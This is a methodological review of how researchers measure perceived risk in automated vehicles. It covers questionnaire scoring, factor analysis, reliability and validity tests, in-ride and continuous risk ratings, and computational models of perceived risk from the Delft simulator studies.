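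The number of scale points can vary even within one study. In *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support*, participants rated risks on a five-point scale, their feelings on a seven-point scale, and benefits on a six-point scale with no neutral option. A 4 is therefore fairly high on the first scale, neutral on the second and mildly favourable on the third.

One can stretch a five-point score onto a seven-point scale:

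new score = 1 + (old score − 1) × 6/4

On Sun and colleagues' two safety items, people from outside the industry averaged 2.69 out of 5, which the formula converts to about 3.5 out of 7. Kenesei and colleagues' four items averaged about 4.5 out of 7. The conversion narrows the gap to about one point, which could come from differences in the items, the country or the level of automation. The formula also assumes that people use the steps of both scales in the same way, which they may not.

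An agreement scale is convenient because one set of labels fits every statement, but each answer requires two judgments. To rate "an accident seemed likely", a passenger has to judge the chance of an accident and then decide how strongly she agrees that it counts as likely. If she is quite sure that the chance was moderate, she may not know whether to answer 4 or 6.

A direct rating skips the second step. In *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?*, participants reported how much risk or threat they had felt, from "not at all" to "extremely". *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change* uses a 2019 survey by BikePGH, a cycling and walking charity in Pittsburgh, that asked 796 people how safe they felt sharing the road with automated vehicles, from very unsafe to very safe. Direct questions in the four-part rating would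 need different labels for reliability, likelihood, uncertainty and safety. Clearer answers would justify the extra labels, though the results would no longer be strictly comparable with those from 2025.

Some respondents have no opinion. *A Transparency Paradox?* required an answer to every statement and had no "don't know" option, so a participant who couldn't judge would probably have chosen "neither agree nor disagree". This can change the average a lot. Suppose 70 people out of 100 answer 6 and the other 30 can't judge. If those 30 choose 4, the mean is 5.4, but if they can choose "don't know" and the researcher leaves them out, it is 6.0.

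An "I don't know" option is useful for three of the four items but confusing for performance uncertainty. A passenger who can't tell how well the car will perform should agree strongly with that item, because it measures her uncertainty. On an item such as accident risk, "I don't know" is a missing answer. Some people will also choose "I don't know" to save effort, so researchers should report how many people chose it. The facial-emotion questionnaire includes the question "Why?" after each rating, which can show what a middle answer meant but takes much longer.

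### Scoring the answers

The numbers in the table below are illustrative. The second column gives a worried passenger's answers, and the fourth gives a calm passenger's. The researcher reverses the answers to the two favourable statements by subtracting each from 8, the sum of the lowest and highest possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, she would subtract each from 6.

| Statement | Worried passenger's answer | Her risk score | Calm passenger's answer | Her risk score |
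|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car drove reliably | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| An accident seemed likely | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| I was unsure how well it would perform | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The drive was safe for me | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The correct scores are 5.5 and 2.5. If the researcher forgets to reverse the favourable items, both passengers score 4.0, and the three-point difference between them disappears. The mistake is easy to miss because 4.0 is a plausible score.

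Avetisyan and colleagues do not describe their coding, but their results suggest that they avoided this mistake. Mean risk was 1.3 to 1.5 points higher after the drive with errors, depending on what participants had been told about risk beforehand. If they had left favourable items unreversed, lower ratings for reliability and safety would have cancelled much of the rise in the other two items. They probably either reversed the favourable items or worded all four as risks.

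Researchers need a rule for missing answers, preferably one chosen before anyone sees the data. If the worried passenger skips the safety item, the mean of her other three scores is 5.3, close to the original 5.5. The sum, however, falls from 22 to 16, which makes her look much less worried.

A plain mean gives each item the same weight. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), a virtual-reality study of vehicles with external displays that signal to pedestrians, instead used a factor score for risk perception. To calculate one, researchers specify which items belong together, estimate how closely each follows the shared factor, and give more weight to those that follow it closely. This makes sense when some items are much better than others. But the weights depend on the sample, and the result is usually no longer on the original scale, so other researchers can't reproduce it without the details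 of the model. For four untested items, the plain mean is the better choice.

### Same mean, different answers

Suppose a third passenger has risk scores of 7 for reliability, 4 for accident risk, 7 for performance uncertainty and 4 for safety. Her mean is 5.5, the same as the worried passenger's. She seems to find the car erratic without being especially afraid of a crash, and an engineer might want to know that. Reporting the four scores separately would show this, but each score comes from a single item and is much noisier than the mean.

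Every answer contains some error, perhaps because the respondent misread a word or hesitated between two boxes. The gap between two scores contains the errors of both:

observed gap = real gap + error in one answer − error in the other

Suppose the items' errors are unrelated and each has a standard deviation, or typical size, of one point. The standard deviation of the error is then √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, for the gap between two items, but only 0.5 points for the mean of all four. The worried passenger's one-point gap between accident risk and reliability could easily be chance. The third passenger's three-point gap is harder to dismiss, but only if the errors are about one point in size, and we can't estimate their size from a single answer to each item.

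Using several items for each part would help show whether a gap between parts is real. If the third passenger gave risk scores of 7, 6 and 7 on three reliability items and 4, 3 and 4 on three accident items, the gap would look real. Scores of 7, 3 and 4 for reliability would suggest that the original 7 was a slip or a quirk of one statement. With three items for each part and the same error per item as before, the error in the gap falls from 1.4 points to about 0.8.

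A large sample reduces random error, but not the effect of differences in wording. Kenesei and colleagues' 938 respondents averaged 5.04 on the item about malfunctions causing accidents and 4.10 on the item about the vehicles being risky for them personally. Because each concern was measured with only one item, there is no way to tell whether people worry more about accidents in general than about their own safety, or whether the word "may" makes the first statement easier to accept.

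Comparing the same item across two drives is safer. Suppose agreement with "the car drove reliably" falls by three points after a drive with errors, while agreement with "the drive was safe for me" hardly changes. The wording can't explain the fall, because it was the same both times. But the safety rating may have hardly changed because the item measures perceived safety poorly, and researchers would need more safety items to find out.

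### What to report

Avetisyan and colleagues report the number of answer steps, the end labels, and the mean and standard deviation of the overall risk score in each condition. To let others reuse the measure, a paper should include:

- the description of the vehicle and trip that respondents received, including whose place they were to imagine themselves in
- every item in full, in the order and language in which people read it, with a translation if needed
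- the source of each item and any changes to it
- the number of answer steps, all their labels, and whether respondents could skip an item or choose "don't know"
- which items the researchers reversed, and whether a high score means high risk
- how they combined the items, including any weights and the rule for missing answers
- the mean and standard deviation of each item in each condition, as well as those of the composite
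- the correlations between items, and a reliability figure for every score that combines several of them

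## Testing whether the dimensions are reliable and distinct

A questionnaire designed to measure four dimensions may measure only one. To check, a researcher needs several items for each dimension, such as three statements each for reliability, accident risk, performance uncertainty and safety. She can test these items in stages, starting before any respondent has seen them. Most of the statistical tests assume a reflective model, in which all the items in a group reflect the same feeling, so they are poorly suited to judging a total score that combines separate risks.

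### Expert review and pilot

Experts check whether the items cover the intended risks and whether respondents will understand them. For *Development and validation of the Automated Vehicle Acceptance Questionnaire for Pedestrians (AVAQ-P)*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) sent their draft questionnaire to about 20 experts at their own organisations and reworded the items these experts found unclear. Experts are good at catching ambiguous questions, but they can't show that the public draws the same distinctions as researchers.

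In *Construct Validity and Test–Retest Reliability of the Automated Vehicle User Perception Survey*, Mason, Classen and colleagues (2021) tested a survey that had already been through focus groups and expert review. Its 28 items covered 11 topics, including perceived safety and trust. The answers of 312 American adults fell into only four groups: intention to use, perceived barriers, well-being and experience with technology.

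A pilot can also reveal practical problems. In *Assessing acceptance of electric automated vehicles after exposure*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019) surveyed 125 people who had just ridden a driverless shuttle around a hospital campus in Berlin. Four people accounted for 55% of the missing answers, presumably because they hadn't turned the page. Some found the list of emotions funny, partly because it included both "bored" and "bored stiff".

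The fear items provided very little information. Scores could range from 3 to 15, and the median was 3, so at least half of the respondents gave the lowest possible score. Low scores are unsurprising on a shuttle that never exceeded 12 km/h and had a trained operator on board. The same items might work well after a drive in which the car nearly hits someone, so a pilot study should use the same kind of ride as the main study.

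### Factor analysis

Exploratory factor analysis groups items by their correlations, without assuming in advance which belong together. Take four illustrative items, two on reliability and two on accident risk, with these correlations:

| | Reliability 1 | Reliability 2 | Accident 1 | Accident 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reliability 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
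| Accident 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Accident 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |

Many researchers start with principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. It turns the four items into four components and gives each an eigenvalue, which is the amount of variation the component accounts for, in units of one item's variation. Here the eigenvalues are 2.4, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.2. Researchers commonly keep only the components with eigenvalues above 1, since the others account for less variation than a single item does. That leaves two dimensions here. If items from different pairs correlated at 0.75 instead of 0.3, the eigenvalues would be 3.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, leaving only one dimension.

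In practice, items seldom group as neatly as researchers expect. Zoellick and colleagues expected nine groups of items, but the eigenvalue rule gave seven and a plot of the eigenvalues suggested ten. Perceived safety did not form its own group in either solution, and its items overlapped with trust and intention to use.

Researchers also have to name the groups they find. In the pedestrian questionnaire, the item "I would trust the automated vehicle" and all three safety items were grouped with items about easy, relaxing and enjoyable travel. Nordhoff and colleagues called this group performance expectancy and used the name "trust" for another group, which included an item about intentionally stepping onto the road in front of an automated vehicle. A pedestrian might do that because she trusts the vehicle to brake or because she is reckless, and factor analysis can't distinguish between these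 reasons because it only shows which answers go together.

Factor analysis also cannot find a dimension that the questionnaire barely covers. *Simplifying acceptance* (Aasvik, Ulleberg and Hagenzieker, 2024) surveyed 1,902 Norwegians about a small self-driving bus. Items on trust, riskiness, traffic safety and usefulness all fell into one group. The paper also cites an analysis of more than 18,000 respondents in which a single acceptance factor accounted for 55% of the variation in 41 variables. Results from such large samples make it doubtful that people separate risk, trust and usefulness as neatly as researchers do. But the Norwegian survey had only one item on whether the bus was risky and one on whether people would trust it, so neither had much chance of forming its own group. Unease about other passengers, which had several items, did form a separate group.

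Confirmatory factor analysis measures how well the researcher's proposed grouping of items reproduces the observed correlations. Two measures of fit are common. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how much better the model fits than one in which all the items are unrelated, with 1 being the best score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, so 0 is best.

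Researchers disagree about what counts as a good fit. Abbasi and colleagues wanted a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.05 for their six facets of risk. Nordhoff and colleagues set their limits at 0.95 and 0.08, and their final five-factor model missed both, with a CFI of 0.89 and an RMSEA of 0.10. One item also had a standardised loading of 1.01, which implies a slightly negative error variance. That is impossible, and it often means that a factor has too few items or the sample is too small. The item's factor had two items, and the sample was 136 people. Nordhoff and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the analysis confirmed the questionnaire's validity and reliability.

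The nine-factor model in the Berlin study also fitted poorly, with a CFI of 0.82 and an RMSEA of 0.09. But when Zoellick and colleagues analysed the four perceived safety items alone, a one-factor model fitted almost perfectly. These results are compatible because one factor was enough to explain how the four items related to each other, but the items were also related to trust and intention, which analysing each scale separately doesn't show.

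A confirmatory analysis is also a weak test if it uses the same people whose answers suggested the grouping, as in the pedestrian questionnaire. Aasvik and colleagues avoided this by splitting their sample at random, exploring one half and testing the resulting grouping on the other. The four-factor model reached a CFI of 0.945, against 0.821 for a single-factor model, so the grouping was not specific to the half that suggested it. The same grouping might not appear with other items or with people outside Norway.

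Small samples are a problem at every stage because factor analysis works from correlations, which they estimate imprecisely. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* calculated factor scores for risk perception with 45 participants, 35 of whom worked or did research in transport. An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.69 with 45 people, compared with 0.44 to 0.56 with 644.

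### What alpha shows

Once the researcher has a group of items, she needs to know how much random error is in their average. The usual estimate is Cronbach's alpha. In its standardised form it depends on just two numbers, the number of items *k* and the mean correlation between them *r*:

alpha = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.7. The four items in the table above form six pairs. Two pairs correlate at 0.8 and four at 0.3, so the mean correlation is (2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.3) / 6, or about 0.47. Then

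alpha = 4 × 0.47 / (1 + 3 × 0.47) ≈ 0.78

A researcher who looked only at the alpha of 0.78 would probably call the four items a reliable scale and average them, though they measure two different things. Alpha would be the same if all six correlations were 0.47 and there was only one dimension, because it depends on the mean of the correlations and not on their pattern.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* reports an alpha of 0.74 for its eight risk items, which implies a mean correlation between items of only about 0.26. With the same mean correlation, alpha would be 0.58 for four items and 0.85 for sixteen.

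In Berlin, Zoellick and colleagues measured perceived safety with items from a six-item scale whose developers had reported an alpha of 0.86. They left out two items that did not suit a driverless shuttle, and the remaining four had an alpha of 0.64. They then dropped "Using AVs requires increased attention", which is more about attention than safety, and alpha rose to 0.69. By the formula, six items as closely related as these three would have an alpha of about 0.82, so most of the gap between 0.69 and 0.86 comes from the shorter scale.

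All the scales that the Berlin researchers kept had alphas of at least 0.69, even though the factor analysis had not recovered the planned constructs. Intention to use had one of the higher alphas, 0.83, but Zoellick and colleagues themselves describe its three items as almost identical. People will answer such similar questions consistently, which raises alpha. A habit of agreeing with every statement can also raise it if all the items are worded in the same direction.

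### Telling two scales apart

Discriminant validity is evidence that two scales measure different things. A common test is the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which compares correlations between scales with correlations within them:

HTMT = mean correlation across scales A and B / √(mean correlation within A × mean correlation within B)

For the reliability and accident items, this ratio is 0.3 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.375, so the scales are clearly distinct. If the correlation between reliability and accident items were 0.75 instead, the ratio would be 0.75 / 0.8, or about 0.94. An accident item would correlate with the reliability items almost as strongly as with the other accident item, and the two scales would not be distinct by the usual standards. But alpha for the four items together would rise from 0.78 to 0.93, so a researcher who judged the scale by alpha alone would think it had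 improved.

The usual cut-offs are 0.85 and 0.90. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, applied the stricter one. Its highest ratio, 0.82 between trust and privacy, passed, but the researchers noted how close the two concepts were. Researchers can also check whether the confidence interval for the ratio stays below 1. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles* (2026), a survey in 17 countries, found several pairs of constructs with ratios above 0.90 but intervals below 1, and so reported partial support for discriminant validity.

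The confidence interval test only rules out a perfect correlation, so with thousands of respondents even a ratio of 0.97 can pass. Fixed cut-offs ignore sampling error, so a ratio of 0.83 from 70 people passes even though it could easily be 0.93 in the population. The usual cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.90 are also arbitrary, since two distinct dimensions can be closely related.

It makes more sense to report the ratio with its interval and judge it by how the scales will be used. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the separate effects of perceived risk and trust on intention to use a vehicle. If the two correlate at 0.94, the standard error of each effect is almost three times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated. She may then be unable to tell which of them affects intention, even if the scales are distinct enough to describe people.

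An older test, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, uses the average variance extracted, which is the mean of the squared standardised loadings on a factor. Its square root should be larger than the factor's correlation with any other factor. In *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025), a study of pedestrians' crossing intentions, trust had an average variance extracted of 0.694, whose square root is 0.833, and correlated with safety at 0.845. Trust therefore narrowly fails the criterion, although the paper describes its discriminant validity as adequate. Safety and trust are the pair of factors that matters most for research on perceived risk.

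The pedestrian questionnaire passes the same test easily. Before the videos, the highest correlation between its constructs was 0.455, and the smallest square root was 0.812. But Nordhoff and colleagues used rank correlations between people's scores, which measurement error lowers, so the test was easier to pass. The test also did not cover safety or trust as separate scales, because the safety items had already been merged into performance expectancy and the trust items had been dropped.

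### Asking the same people again

Alpha is calculated from a single sitting, so it can't show whether people would give similar answers next week. In a test–retest study, the same people answer twice, and the researcher assumes their views have not changed in between. Mason and colleagues invited 137 people to repeat their survey after two weeks, and 84 did. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people, ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 for the three subscales they kept.

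These figures are good, but the people who came back may have been more careful than those who didn't. The survey's apparent stability also depends on the choice of statistic. For the survey as a whole, the intraclass correlation was 0.95, but the rank correlation between the two sittings was only 0.76. Scores can also be stable but wrong, because people who always read an item about accidents as a question about breakdowns will give the same answer both times.

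Retesting is harder when people rate a particular drive. A participant who watches the same video twice knows the second time that the car will stop for the cyclist, so she may reasonably give a lower rating. If she instead rates the drive from memory two weeks later, her rating also depends on how well she remembers it. It would be better to show her two different drives that a separate group has rated as equally risky, though part of any difference in her ratings would still come from the drives.

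Asking the same questions before and after an experience is not a retest. Pedestrians in the 2025 study answered the acceptance items before and after watching short videos of an approaching automated vehicle. Their expectation that the vehicle would recognise them fell from 5.83 to 5.51 out of 7. The videos may have changed their minds, so the drop is weak evidence about the item's reliability. Nordhoff and colleagues list the lack of a retest among the study's limitations.

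### Comparing groups and countries

If one country scores higher than another, its people may perceive more risk, or they may understand the items differently. Measurement invariance means that the items work in the same way in both groups. Researchers usually test it in three steps:

- The same items group together in each country. Without this, the scores don't measure the same thing.
- The loadings are equal, so a given rise in perceived risk moves each answer by the same amount. Researchers can then compare how risk relates to other variables, such as trust.
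- People with the same level of perceived risk give the same average answer to each item. Only then can researchers compare the countries' mean scores.

Suppose Germans and Colombians feel equally uneasy about driverless shuttles, but one item sounds milder in Spanish than in German. Colombians will agree with it more readily, so their mean risk score will be higher only because of the translation. The scale would then fail the third step, even if it passed the first two.

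Often only some items pass, which is called partial invariance. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) uses a general scale of trust in technology for which earlier analyses had found partial invariance across countries. Researchers can still compare countries if they allow for the items that differ, but a plain average of all the items may mislead. The dread item that changed groups between Japan and Israel in Khan and colleagues' surveys is a more serious failure because it occurs at the first step.

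Groupings can change even within a country. Nordhoff and colleagues report that Deb and colleagues (2017) planned five factors for an earlier pedestrian questionnaire but could keep only three: safety, interaction and compatibility. One French study later recovered the original five. A second French study found three, but they were positive attitude, social norms and compatibility. Because the two French results differ, nationality can't be the whole explanation.

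*Development of a Perceived Security Scale for Shared Automated Vehicles (PSSAV)* (2023) presents a scale developed with participants from Germany and Colombia. A pilot with 60 Germans came first. Then 114 Germans and 101 Colombians each watched videos of either a good or a bad ride in an automated shuttle bus. The exploratory analysis suggested that trust, privacy and control are the main parts of perceived security. The paper reports that the scale was reliable and that scores differed between the good and bad rides, and it takes this difference as a sign of construct validity.

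That is useful evidence that the scale responds to what happens on board, but it doesn't show that the three parts are distinct, since a bad ride could lower scores on all three. About 100 people per country is also a small sample for comparing loadings, just as 45 is for estimating them. Because trust is one of the parts, a researcher can't use the total score to test whether feeling secure leads people to trust the vehicle.

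### Perceived-risk scales in late 2026

Researchers call questionnaires "validated" after very different amounts of testing. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, use the word after calculating alphas, which they do not report, and comparing two groups of 18 shuttle passengers. One group saw a display of the shuttle's driving data and gave higher ratings for ease of use, enjoyment and sense of control. Ratings of perceived safety and trust did not differ significantly. The comparison shows that some of the scales can detect a difference between rides, but it does not test whether safety and trust are separate.

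The most thoroughly tested multi-dimensional scale of perceived risk that covers automated vehicles seems to be the one in *Measuring perceived risk in intelligent system interaction*, a preprint. It also covers systems that support medical and financial decisions. The researchers explored the structure with 644 people, ran confirmatory analyses with 639, and settled on six factors:

- probability and severity of harm
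- performance integrity
- affective risk
- operational cost
- social appraisal
- third-party risk

The preprint reports good reliability and discriminant validity, and the scores predicted trust, satisfaction and intention to use. Its abstract mentions neither a retest nor a test of invariance across the three kinds of system. Invariance matters here because a bad investment tip and a crash are very different harms. Six factors might fit the combined answers well even if answers about cars alone form only three or four. Anyone using the scale for vehicles should first repeat the confirmatory analysis on vehicle passengers.

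Abbasi and colleagues' six facets are specific to shared automated vehicles and have been through a confirmatory analysis, but only in one city, and they include little about crashes. *Development of a measurement instrument for pedestrians' initial trust in automated vehicles* (2024) has seven constructs and 436 respondents, but it measures trust rather than risk. As of late 2026, no multi-dimensional scale of perceived risk made for automated vehicles appears to have passed the full set of tests.

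The four-part rating is at a much earlier stage. If Avetisyan and colleagues publish the correlations between its parts, they should report each drive separately, because combining the drives would be misleading. Suppose that among people who watched the same drive, ratings of reliability and accident risk were uncorrelated, each with a standard deviation of one point. If the errors made both ratings 1.5 points worse, the ratings would correlate at 0.36 in the combined data, only because one drive was worse than the other.

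## Asking during a ride and comparing answers with bodily signals

Avetisyan and colleagues collected the four-part rating once per drive, right after each video ended, so participants who watched the version with errors had to sum up several failures in one set of answers. If a participant gave accident risk a 6, we can't tell whether she was uneasy throughout or only at one moment. To find out, researchers can ask at other times or record signals that don't depend on asking, such as heart rate, which Avetisyan and colleagues also recorded.

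### When to ask

| Moment | What the rating captures | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Before any ride | Expectations | People have to imagine the vehicle |
| After the ride | An overall judgement | People remember the worst moment and the end best |
| After each event | The reaction to one manoeuvre | Repeated questions make people look out for danger |
| Continuously | The rise and fall of risk | People forget to respond, or respond late |

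Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, had 30 people drive a Toyota with adaptive cruise control and steering support for about an hour on Dutch roads. Before the drive, people rated the risk they expected, which averaged about 38% of the scale's range. Afterwards they rated the risk they had experienced, which averaged 34%, a difference small enough to be chance.

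Ratings given after a ride also depend on memory. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) compared the pain that patients reported during a colonoscopy with their later memory of it, and found that the later ratings followed the worst and final moments and hardly depended on how long the procedure took. A passenger might feel a risk of 4 out of 10 throughout one ten-minute automated ride, and on another feel a risk of 1 for nine minutes and 8 in the last minute. The second ride has the lower average, 1.7 against 4, but if she goes by the peak and the end, she will call it much riskier. If the frightening minute came first, she might rate the two rides about the same. Researchers who compare whole rides should therefore vary when the dangerous event happens.

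Asking after each event relies less on memory. In *User Evaluation of Passenger Assistance System Concepts on Public Highways*, passengers rated their discomfort on a tablet after every traffic situation. They rated lane changes the most uncomfortable, which a single rating at the end could not have shown. But questions interrupt the ride. *How Do Drivers Perceive Risks During Automated Driving Scenarios?* asked nothing until the end, because a pause just before the staged accident might have made it less realistic. The paper then treated answers about "the whole scenario" as ratings of the drive before the accident, though participants had already experienced the accident and the question didn't exclude it.

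Continuous ratings can be collected without a pause. In *Long-term One-year Stability of Discomfort Perception in Automated Driving*, 28 people pressed a lever to report discomfort during simulated drives, then did so again a year later. Their average ratings for whole drives correlated at 0.62 to 0.82 across the year, so people who reported more discomfort the first time tended to do so again. However, averaging discards information about when discomfort occurred, which is the main reason to collect continuous ratings.

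Supervising a real car leaves little attention for such a task. In Stapel and colleagues' study, drivers had a pressure sensor on the right thumb and were meant to squeeze it whenever they perceived risk. Half of the 30 drivers sometimes forgot to squeeze it, half sometimes squeezed it late, and only eight reported no difficulty. Passengers have less to do, and participants in *Risk Assessment by a Passenger of an Autonomous Vehicle Among Pedestrians* could concentrate on the rating device because they sat in a simulator with no driving task.

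### Text, video, simulator or road

Researchers can cheaply send a written description to thousands of people, but the answers are hypothetical. With a video, everyone judges the same event, though they feel no movement and can't intervene. In a simulator they can intervene, and researchers can stage near misses without hurting anyone. Some simulators also move, but researchers in the Delft study below left the motion platform off, so participants saw hard braking without feeling it.

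On the road, the danger and the forces are real, but each driver meets different traffic. In Stapel and colleagues' study, drivers who were new to automation happened to meet about six more merging vehicles per hour than experienced users did, so any difference in ratings between the two groups could have come from the traffic. A rating of 5 for a video does not represent the same amount of risk as a 5 on a motorway, so comparing events within one setting is safer than comparing scores across settings.

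### The Delft study of merging and braking vehicles

In a 2022 study, He and colleagues put 25 drivers, 19 men and 6 women aged 24 to 76, in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. The participants supervised a Level 2 car at 100 km/h on a motorway. In most events another car merged 5, 15 or 25 metres ahead, and the traffic in front braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s². These nine combinations, plus one event with hard braking and no merging, each occurred twice in random order, with about a minute between events.

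After each event the experimenter asked how dangerous it had been. Participants also pressed a sensor on the steering wheel throughout the drive, harder when they felt less safe, and a bar of ten lights showed them their current rating. He and colleagues fitted this equation to the spoken ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

risk = 9.38 − 2.47 × ln(smallest gap in metres) + 0.20 × braking in m/s² − 0.04 × years licensed + 0.47 if the driver is a woman

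Doubling the smallest gap lowers the predicted rating by about 1.7 points, and braking at 8 instead of 2 m/s² raises it by 1.2. The sex difference is uncertain because there were only six women. The equation explains 94% of the variation in the events' average ratings but only 49% of the variation in individual ratings, so it is much better at ranking events than at predicting what a particular driver will feel.

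The average peak of the continuous ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average spoken rating. He and colleagues concluded that the continuous ratings were accurate, but the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The same people gave both ratings within seconds of each other, after seeing the lights. Averaging over participants also removes most of the disagreement. Above all, the comparison used only the height of each peak, not its timing.

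He, Happee and Wang (2024), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, returned to the same data and found that participants had pressed in a fixed pattern, whatever the risk at that moment. They concluded that the presses contained no reliable information about timing. The Delft presses can therefore help to show how dangerous an event seemed, but not when it began to seem dangerous.

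Braking was a useful but rare sign of high perceived risk. Seven of the 25 participants braked in at least one event, and as a group reported more risk and less trust than the others. The other 18 never braked, even in events that most people rated as dangerous, so a driver who doesn't brake may still be afraid. People also brake for other reasons. On the winding part of their route, Stapel and colleagues' drivers braked hard more often with automation than without it, because they used the brake to switch it off before roundabouts. They signalled risk in only 6.5% of hard-braking events.

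Pupil size added less information about perceived risk than the study's summary suggests. Across 397 events, a person's pupils did not widen more when that person pressed harder (correlation 0.03). He and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pupil size reflects perceived risk if an event is risky enough, because average pupil size and average pressure rose and fell together in 18 of the 20 events. But these averages would rise and fall together even if pupils widened by the same amount every time, as long as they widened during the event and narrowed afterwards.

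Average heart rate rose after the events, but no more after dangerous ones than after mild ones. Skin conductance was outside the sensor's range for all but two people, so He and colleagues left it out.

### Reconstructing the course of risk from single ratings

Continuous ratings are hard to collect from thousands of people. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, tried to reconstruct them from ordinary ratings. They cut videos of 105 simulated motorway events into six-second clips and asked 2,164 people online to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. Each person saw 16 events. In each event, a car ahead braked, a car merged and then braked, a car changed lanes, or the automated car itself merged. After quality checks, 141,628 ratings remained, which at six seconds each make up the study's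 "236 hours" of perceived risk.

One rating per clip leaves the shape of the curve open. If three successive clips get a 2, a 7 and a 4, risk may have spiked for half a second in the middle clip or stayed at 7 throughout. He and colleagues narrowed the possibilities with two assumptions:

risk at time *t* = baseline + combined responses to the scripted manoeuvres

rating of a clip ≈ highest risk during the clip

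Each response starts at a time fixed by the script, such as the moment the car ahead brakes. It rises quickly and fades slowly, in a shape estimated from continuous ratings in a simulator. A computer then adjusts the baseline and the size of each response until the peak in each clip roughly matches the rating.

To test the method, He and colleagues took continuous ratings of nine simulator events, kept only the maximum of each six-second stretch and the values at the very start and end, and reconstructed the rest. The typical error was 0.29 points out of 10, and the average rank correlation over time was 0.72. But the simulator data came from 25 people and 18 merging events, as in the 2022 study, so the ratings are almost certainly the sensor presses whose timing He, Happee and Wang had found unreliable. If so, the test shows that the method can reproduce how people pressed the sensor, which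 may differ from how their feelings changed. He's doctoral thesis, *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (2024), describes the online dataset as time-continuous, but the participants supplied only one number per clip, and the rest of each curve is inferred.

The curves show that similar peak ratings can hide large differences in average risk. In one clip, the car followed another closely the whole time. In a second clip, the car ahead braked suddenly. The estimated peaks were similar, 5.4 and 5.1, but the average risk over the clip was 5.4 in the first and 2.8 in the second. He and colleagues say such differences are consistent with people's neglect of duration. However, they had told participants to rate the worst moment, so participants may have ignored duration because the instructions called for it.

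He and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. On events not used in training, its average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for the 2024 model described below. Some of this accuracy came from the study's design, because the script that set the times of the responses also determined when the vehicles braked and changed lanes.

The predictions rose when the car needed to brake harder to avoid a collision, when other vehicles were closer and when speeds were higher. The network relied more on signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the braking required, while risk was rising, and more on spacing and speed while it was falling. These results describe how the network made its predictions, and passengers may use different cues.

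### Calculating risk from the difficulty of avoiding a collision

The 2024 model by He, Happee and Wang starts from a theory of driving by the psychologist Ray Fuller, in which the feeling of risk follows the difficulty of the driving task. They define difficulty as the smallest change in speed or direction that would take the car off a collision course. The calculation has five steps:

1. Check whether another vehicle is on a collision course. Sailors and pilots know that a craft which gets closer without moving to the left or right in their view is going to hit them. Because cars are wide, the model checks the directions between their corners. If some of these shift to the left and others to the right while the distance shrinks, the cars are due to collide.
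2. Find all the speeds and directions at which the automated car would avoid the collision.
3. Measure how far its present velocity is from the nearest of these. This is the avoidance difficulty, in metres per second.
4. Repeat the calculation with the velocities that a cautious driver might expect. These include the effect of any braking or acceleration in progress, plus an allowance for each vehicle unexpectedly moving towards the other.
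5. Multiply the difficulty by a weight that grows with the car's own speed and with the other vehicle's share of their combined mass, since a crash at high speed or with a lorry would be worse.

In symbols, the last two steps are

expected velocity = actual velocity + acceleration × anticipation time + allowance for uncertainty

perceived risk = avoidance difficulty × mass share × (own speed / reference speed)^α

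Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 30 km/h. It would have to slow by 8.3 m/s to match the other car's speed. But it would take six seconds to reach that car, so if both are 1.8 metres wide, it could get past by moving sideways at only 0.3 m/s. The model uses the smaller figure. With a gap of 10 metres, the sideways speed would be about 1.5 m/s, so the difficulty is five times as great. The model treats a change in velocity by steering as no harder than the same change by braking, which He and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. They also tested it with only one other vehicle or obstacle at a time, so the tests didn't cover cases where a vehicle in the next lane prevents the car from swerving.

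The model's inputs are the positions, velocities, accelerations and sizes of the two vehicles, and their masses if these vary. Researchers have to estimate the anticipation times, the allowance for uncertainty and the exponent α from ratings. He and colleagues used ratings from the Delft merging data and from an older experiment in which obstacles suddenly appeared in front of drivers travelling at 90 km/h. In both, the model explained about 90% of the variation in average ratings. Its typical error for a single rating was about 2.3 points out of 10.

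The 2022 equation fitted the merging data equally well, but it explained only 38% of the variation in the obstacle data because it leaves out anything to the side of the car's path. The newer model also transferred better. With settings estimated from one dataset, it explained 79% of the variation in the merging data and 90% in the obstacle data. The model developed from the obstacle data explained none of the variation in the merging data when transferred.

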